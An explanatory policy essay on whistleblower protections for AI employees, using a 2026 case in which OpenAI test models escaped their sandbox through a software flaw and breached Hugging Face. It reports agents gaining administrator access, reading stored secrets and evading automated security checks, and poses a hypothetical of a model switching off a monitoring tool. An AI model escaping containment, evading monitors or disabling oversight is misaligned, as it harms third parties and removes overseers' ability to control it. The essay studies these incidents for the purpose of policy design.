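In June, an OpenAI employee could have published the flaw in Artifactory, or revealed only that models in a test had reached the internet. Many other companies use the same software tool, so publishing the flaw would have helped attackers. Revealing only the escape would have embarrassed OpenAI without showing anyone how it was done.

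By August, OpenAI had disclosed the use of the flaw. The need for secrecy had lasted weeks, whereas an intelligence agency may have to protect an informant's name for decades. Model weights and training methods stay valuable for longer, but an employee rarely needs to reveal them to describe a danger.

Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, accept that publishing safety information can expose intellectual property or help attackers. But they say that outside experts produced much of the useful analysis of the breach, and that many of the best questions came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. Observers wanted to know, for instance, how hard the sandbox was to escape and what instructions the models had received. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants the law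 to make companies publish records of what engineers asked and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Some AI information, such as a working attack method, needs a confidential recipient, but the fact that a company has a dangerous problem does not.

### Who sees the danger first

OpenAI's staff knew about the escapes roughly seven weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that the possibility of models hacking through their own infrastructure had been a focus of the job, so people at the company were concerned about the problem long before May.

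*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites research from other industries that whistleblowers expose 40 per cent of fraud, while internal audits expose 16.5 per cent. The comparison with AI is only suggestive, because people broadly agree on what fraud is, whereas experts may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous.

However, employees are not always the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the test. Outside testers may also find faults that a company's staff missed. A channel open only to employees would exclude both.

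Staff can also have evidence of a danger and misjudge it, as those who handled the June alert did. A colleague who disagreed would have needed someone with the authority to overrule them, and a good channel can give employees access to such a person even when the company already has all the facts.

### Can an official stand in for the public?

Suppose an employee tells a government official about OpenAI's sandbox. The official can find out whether the sandbox is secure, which is a technical question. But whether companies should run hacking tests with the safety filters off, and how much risk those tests should impose on other businesses, are questions about public priorities. If the official settles them in private, the public can't weigh in because it doesn't know they have come up.

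The intelligence record gives little reason to trust an official to judge whether an AI company's tests are acceptable. Judges and most members of the intelligence committees supported the NSA's telephone records programme, and Congress ended it only after Snowden had made it public. An AI official who approved a company's tests in good faith could be just as wrong.

AI employees have more freedom to argue in public than intelligence employees do. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly over safety, according to Mission Local. AI employees can express such opinions without revealing secrets, and even revealing confidential information is seldom a crime for them. Congress could therefore protect some public warnings without weakening the criminal laws on classified information.

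Ganz and Koch advise against trying to protect public disclosure. They write that international best practice protects it when the danger is urgent or grave, or when nobody deals with persistent wrongdoing, but that such protection would be unprecedented in the United States. "Unprecedented" is too strong, at least for government employees. Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, gave her warning to *The Washington Post* and got her job back under federal whistleblower law. The advice makes more sense as a judgement about what Congress would impose on private companies. A bill that protected conversations with reporters would probably meet much more resistance from the industry than S. 1792 has.

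### Is the recipient independent, competent and able to act?

Independence is the easiest of these to achieve. The 2019 and 2025 complaints both depended on officials who worked under the accused or were the accused. A state attorney general does not work for an AI company, and the company cannot fire one.

A federal recipient of whistleblower disclosures might be less detached, because the government is also a customer of AI companies. An official whose department relies on a model may be slow to restrict it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies while the companies pitched ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

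It is harder to ensure that the agencies receiving disclosures are technically competent. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical experts or ready access to them. Some of these experts work outside AI companies. The Next Web reports that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently assessed the July incident and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks but made less effort to avoid humans. An attorney general could hire a similar group to examine an employee's evidence if it had no financial ties to the company.

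The comparison with intelligence agencies is weakest on Congress's ability to act. By law, the President must keep the intelligence committees informed, and Congress controls the agencies' money. An agency that ignores the committees may lose a programme the next year. AI companies get most of their money from customers and investors and have no general duty to brief Congress. After the breach, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

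State attorneys general have more power once harm has occurred. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation. But an investigation normally starts from a suspected violation, and a warning about a lawful test may not point to one. The Labor Department would have even less to do with the danger, because under S. 1792 it could rule on an employee's dismissal but would have no reason to inspect the sandbox.

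Congress or a state could create the missing powers. A House bill announced a week after Hugging Face's disclosure would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Arnold and Llerena want regular reports on unreleased models, and they want agencies to have the power to investigate. They also criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about a company's internal use of AI. A warning is of little use if the state agency that receives it has limited authority and cannot share it.

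### Can a remedy repair the harm?

AI employees have a large advantage over intelligence employees in regaining their jobs and access. Since *Egan*, courts have generally refused to review the loss of a security clearance, and an external panel can only recommend that an agency reconsider. Nothing comparable prevents a judge from ordering an AI company to reinstate an engineer and restore access to its models.

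Back pay is a more complicated remedy at AI companies because much of an engineer's pay can be equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures in which the median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. S. 1792 would award double back pay. If half of an engineer's pay is equity and a court counts only the salary as back pay, the doubled award would equal the engineer's normal total pay. The doubling would replace the lost equity and add no further deterrent. If the shares had risen in the meantime, the engineer would be worse off than a colleague who had kept quiet. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably take lost equity into account, but they want legislators to remove the doubt.

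Some whistleblowers need protection before a court rules. Many people in the AI industry are not US citizens and need an employer to sponsor their visas. An engineer who loses a job may have to leave the country before a court hears the case, and back pay two years later will not restore the life they had. Ganz and Koch propose letting these whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred.

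Families are another source of pressure. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An employee may be willing to risk their own job but not their partner's.

Employers may also claim that a warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. This argument applies particularly well to safety staff such as evaluators, whose job is to report problems. Ganz and Koch want AI laws to reject it expressly, as the intelligence rules on security clearances already do.

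### One warning under four sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a security engineer at OpenAI learns on 1 June 2026 that models in testing have reached the internet. The engineer concludes that the test is poorly contained and that a model could attack another company. No law sets a standard for sandboxes, and the engineer wants the company to stop the test until it fixes the sandbox.

Suppose the test belonged to an intelligence agency and the engineer worked for a contractor. Under the urgent concern procedure, if the engineer submitted a complaint on 1 June and confirmed the same day that they intended to tell Congress, the ICIG would have until 14 June to judge its credibility. The DNI would then have until 21 June, 25 days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

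The poor containment is probably a serious "deficiency", although managers who had accepted the risk could call the complaint a disagreement over policy. The timetable also holds only if everyone meets the deadlines, and the complainant in 2025 waited more than eight months for security direction.

Under SB 53, the engineer probably counts as a covered employee, because their job is close enough to the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger also fits two of the causes the law lists, an autonomous cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. The harder requirement is that the engineer have reasonable cause to believe an escape could do harm on the catastrophic scale the law sets.

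The breach injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, but in June the engineer could only judge what might happen. A model that can break into one company's servers might also break into a hospital's. Still, the engineer would have to defend that prediction in court. If OpenAI's published framework promised secure test environments and the company had not provided one, the engineer could report a violation without having to predict casualties.

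The anonymous internal channel might have been too slow, because the company only has to share reports with its directors once a quarter. Unless someone passed this report on early, the directors could have learned about the sandbox only after the breach.

SB 53 may also not have required OpenAI to report the breach to the state. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena are less certain, and the law's wording supports them, because the exclusion applies to deception during a test designed to provoke deception, and this test was designed to measure hacking. They think it would be harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. An engineer who accused OpenAI of failing to report the breach could therefore be wrong about the law, but should still be protected if the mistake was reasonable.

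S. 1792 would require the engineer to show that the company responded poorly to a substantial and specific danger. An engineer who told a manager on 1 June and saw the test continue after the second alert on 27 June would have good evidence of a poor response. The danger was also likely and imminent, because models had already escaped and the test was still running. Its severity is more debatable, since a break-in at a software company does not obviously threaten public safety or national security.

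The engineer might also report an "AI security vulnerability", a category that doesn't require any danger to the public. During the incident, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. A network that weak might also have let a thief reach the company's newest model.

Under the principles in the 2024 letter, the engineer could have sent the warning to OpenAI's board, a regulator and an independent organisation on the same day. If OpenAI had no adequate process for this, the engineer could have told the public that the test was unsafe without revealing the flaw in the software service. However, the principles bind only companies that adopt them and do not provide for a court or agency to enforce them.

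| | Urgent concern, by analogy | SB 53 | S. 1792, if enacted | 2024 letter, if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules cover the warning? | Probably, unless officials see a policy dispute | Only with reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, or if the company broke its own framework or another rule | Probably, after a poor response by managers | Yes |
| Who outside the company may hear it? | The two intelligence committees | The state Attorney General or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | A regulator and an independent organisation, or the public if there is no adequate process |
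| When could they hear it? | By 21 June, if officials meet every deadline | 1 June | Soon after managers fail to respond | 1 June |
| Could they stop the test? | Not directly, but Congress controls the agency's money | No clear power | No new power | No, although the company's board could |
| What if the engineer loses the job? | A panel can recommend a remedy | A court can order one | The Labor Department or a court can order reinstatement and double back pay | The engineer must rely on the company's promise |

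The three AI regimes would let the engineer reach an outsider without waiting for a gatekeeper. But the company's own directors are the only people in the table with clear authority to stop the test. No recipient could have warned Hugging Face specifically, because in June nobody knew which company the models would attack.

### Employees who also do classified work

Some AI company employees hold security clearances and work on government projects, and their number may grow. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for the Defense Department's large AI contractors.

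Suppose an AI company employee helps an intelligence agency run the company's model on a classified network and sees the model switch off a monitoring tool. The employee may use the urgent concern procedure, which is open to contractors. But giving classified evidence to California's Attorney General could be a crime, because state officials are not automatically authorised to receive it. S. 1792 would not help, since it protects only lawful disclosures.

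If the employee later saw the commercial version of the model do the same thing on the company's own computers, they could report that to the Attorney General under SB 53, as long as the danger met the law's threshold. They would have to leave out what had happened on the classified network, even if it was the best evidence that the behavior was not a fluke. The state would then investigate without that evidence, and the intelligence committees might hear only about the classified incident.

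Reprisal is also harder to challenge. If an agency revoked the employee's clearance and the company then dismissed them, a court following *Egan* might refuse to hear the case. The employee's best argument might be that the company had plenty of unclassified work and chose not to offer them any, because a judge could examine that choice without reviewing the clearance decision.

An agency official might also tell the company to remove the employee from the project. In May 2026 the Senate passed S. 4631, which would protect contractors when a federal employee orders a reprisal, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026). The House passed its own version, which does not cover intelligence contractors, as FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* reports. An AI engineer on an Army project could therefore gain protection that a colleague on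 a CIA project would lack. The Senate's bill was on the House's schedule for 30 November, according to Newsroom America, but it does not appear to have become law by early December.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC's whistleblower program is another possible model. The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful case against a company. Between 2012 and mid-2025, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers, according to Bullock and Arnold. The average award was about $5 million, although a few very large awards raise that figure. A payment of that size could replace much of the equity that an AI employee stands to lose.

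But the awards are paid from financial penalties, so they depend on a violation. The engineer who warned about the sandbox would probably have earned nothing, because there might have been no penalty to share. An AI reward scheme for lawful dangers would need another source of money and a way to value a disaster that never happened. It might also attract exaggerated warnings, since there would be no penalty to confirm that a report was right.

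The SEC's Rule 21F-17 would be easier to copy. It forbids companies to obstruct reports to the commission, including through confidentiality agreements. The SEC can punish a company for the agreement itself, even if nobody has tried to report anything. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. They add that companies keep writing such agreements, so the record may reflect stricter enforcement, widespread violations or both.

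SEC Rule 21F-17 covers only reports of securities violations, as does the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act may protect employees of publicly traded AI companies if their disclosures involve fraud against investors or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An AI version of the rule would have to cover reports of danger, and an agency would have to enforce it. The SEC's reward programme also accepts information from outsiders, which would help the unpaid researchers whom S. 1792 leaves out.

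### The nuclear industry

Like AI companies, nuclear plant operators are private businesses that run a dangerous technology and have both commercial and security secrets to protect. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act bars nuclear employers, including contractors, from punishing employees who raise safety concerns covered by the nuclear laws. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, twice as long as S. 1792 allows, and may go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year.

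Reports of the danger itself go to a different agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, keeps inspectors at them and can order a reactor to shut down. Under the statute, the commission may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard on the grounds that the employee's dismissal is still in dispute. The commission's rules also forbid agreements that stop employees from taking safety concerns to it.

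A similar regulator could have inspected OpenAI's sandbox in June without waiting to see whether the company retaliated against the engineer. It would need a licensing system or some other legal authority over AI companies, which neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 creates. The two measures copy employee protections from older industries but don't provide the inspectors who make a report useful.

Even a powerful expert regulator can be slow to listen. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, raised concerns for years about how the plant handled its spent fuel. He petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1995, and *Time* put the case on its cover the following year. The publicity made his complaint much harder to ignore, though acting on it was still up to the regulator.

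### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches of the Act anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative calls it the first whistleblowing channel that specialises in AI. Ganz and Koch both advised on the tool's creation, so they are not neutral judges of it. The tool is too new for outsiders to assess its results.

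The EU's general whistleblowing directive sets deadlines that American law lacks. According to Ganz and Koch, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. They think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen, and that deadlines help counter it. If those deadlines had applied to the engineer's warning on 1 June, authorities would have had to acknowledge it by 8 June but could have taken until about September to give feedback.

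The AI Act might not have covered the problem anyway. It requires providers of the most capable models to secure them and report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model it never released did most of the hacking. European protection would also do little for someone in San Francisco, because an EU authority cannot order a California company to reinstate an engineer there.

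### The case for a cleared AI recipient

Suppose Congress created an office that employed its own AI engineers, all with security clearances. Any employee or contractor could contact it directly. It could demand a company's test records, inspect its systems and order a short pause if it found a serious danger.

The engineer who contacted this office on 1 June could have handed over the network records. The office's staff could have confirmed that models were reaching the internet, found the flaw and ordered OpenAI to stop the test until it repaired the service. Hugging Face would probably have escaped the attack, and no hacker would have learned about the flaw from the news. A journalist with the same tip could have published an anonymous allegation but could not have demanded the records or stopped the test.

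The office could also receive both the classified and unclassified parts of a warning from someone who does classified work. It could compare reports from rival companies and notice shared problems that no single employee would see. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta apparently had such a problem in 2026, when each disclosed incidents in which models had escaped tests or acted without authorisation. A federal office would also be suited to handling national security dangers, which Arnold and Llerena think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to address.

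Companies would have less to fear from such an office than from the press, because their trade secrets would stay confidential. That would weaken their main argument against broad protection. Employees with doubtful evidence could also ask for an expert opinion before damaging anyone's reputation.

### The case against one

When an office works in secret, the public may not find out about its mistakes. If the office had told the engineer in June that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, the public would not have known that anyone had asked. After the breach, the company could have cited that official approval in its defence.

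The office would have reasons to be lenient. The government uses the same companies' models for defence and intelligence, and wants American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. The office would probably recruit many of its experts from AI companies, and some would expect to return. It might also classify what employees told it. An employee who then revealed the same company secret elsewhere could go to prison, whereas before they would have risked a lawsuit.

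An official channel also changes how people judge those who go around it. The House intelligence committee criticised Snowden for not using the official routes, although using them would very probably not have ended the telephone records programme. AI companies could similarly portray an employee who spoke publicly as disloyal because an approved office was available, even if that office worked badly.

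Most of these objections would be weaker if employees could take their warnings elsewhere when the office missed a deadline or gave no reasons, and if the office had to publish how many warnings it received and what it did about them. The objections are much stronger if the office is the only lawful recipient. The case for the office depends on its power to inspect and pause, because without that power it would be another recipient unable to act on warnings.

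Disagreements over evidence that is too dangerous to publish would be hard to resolve under any design. An employee might show the office a set of prompts that make a model produce instructions for a nerve agent, and the office's experts might wrongly conclude that the instructions would not work. Publishing the prompts to prove the experts wrong could get people killed. The employee could still tell the public that the office had dismissed a serious warning, and a second group of experts could examine the prompts in confidence.
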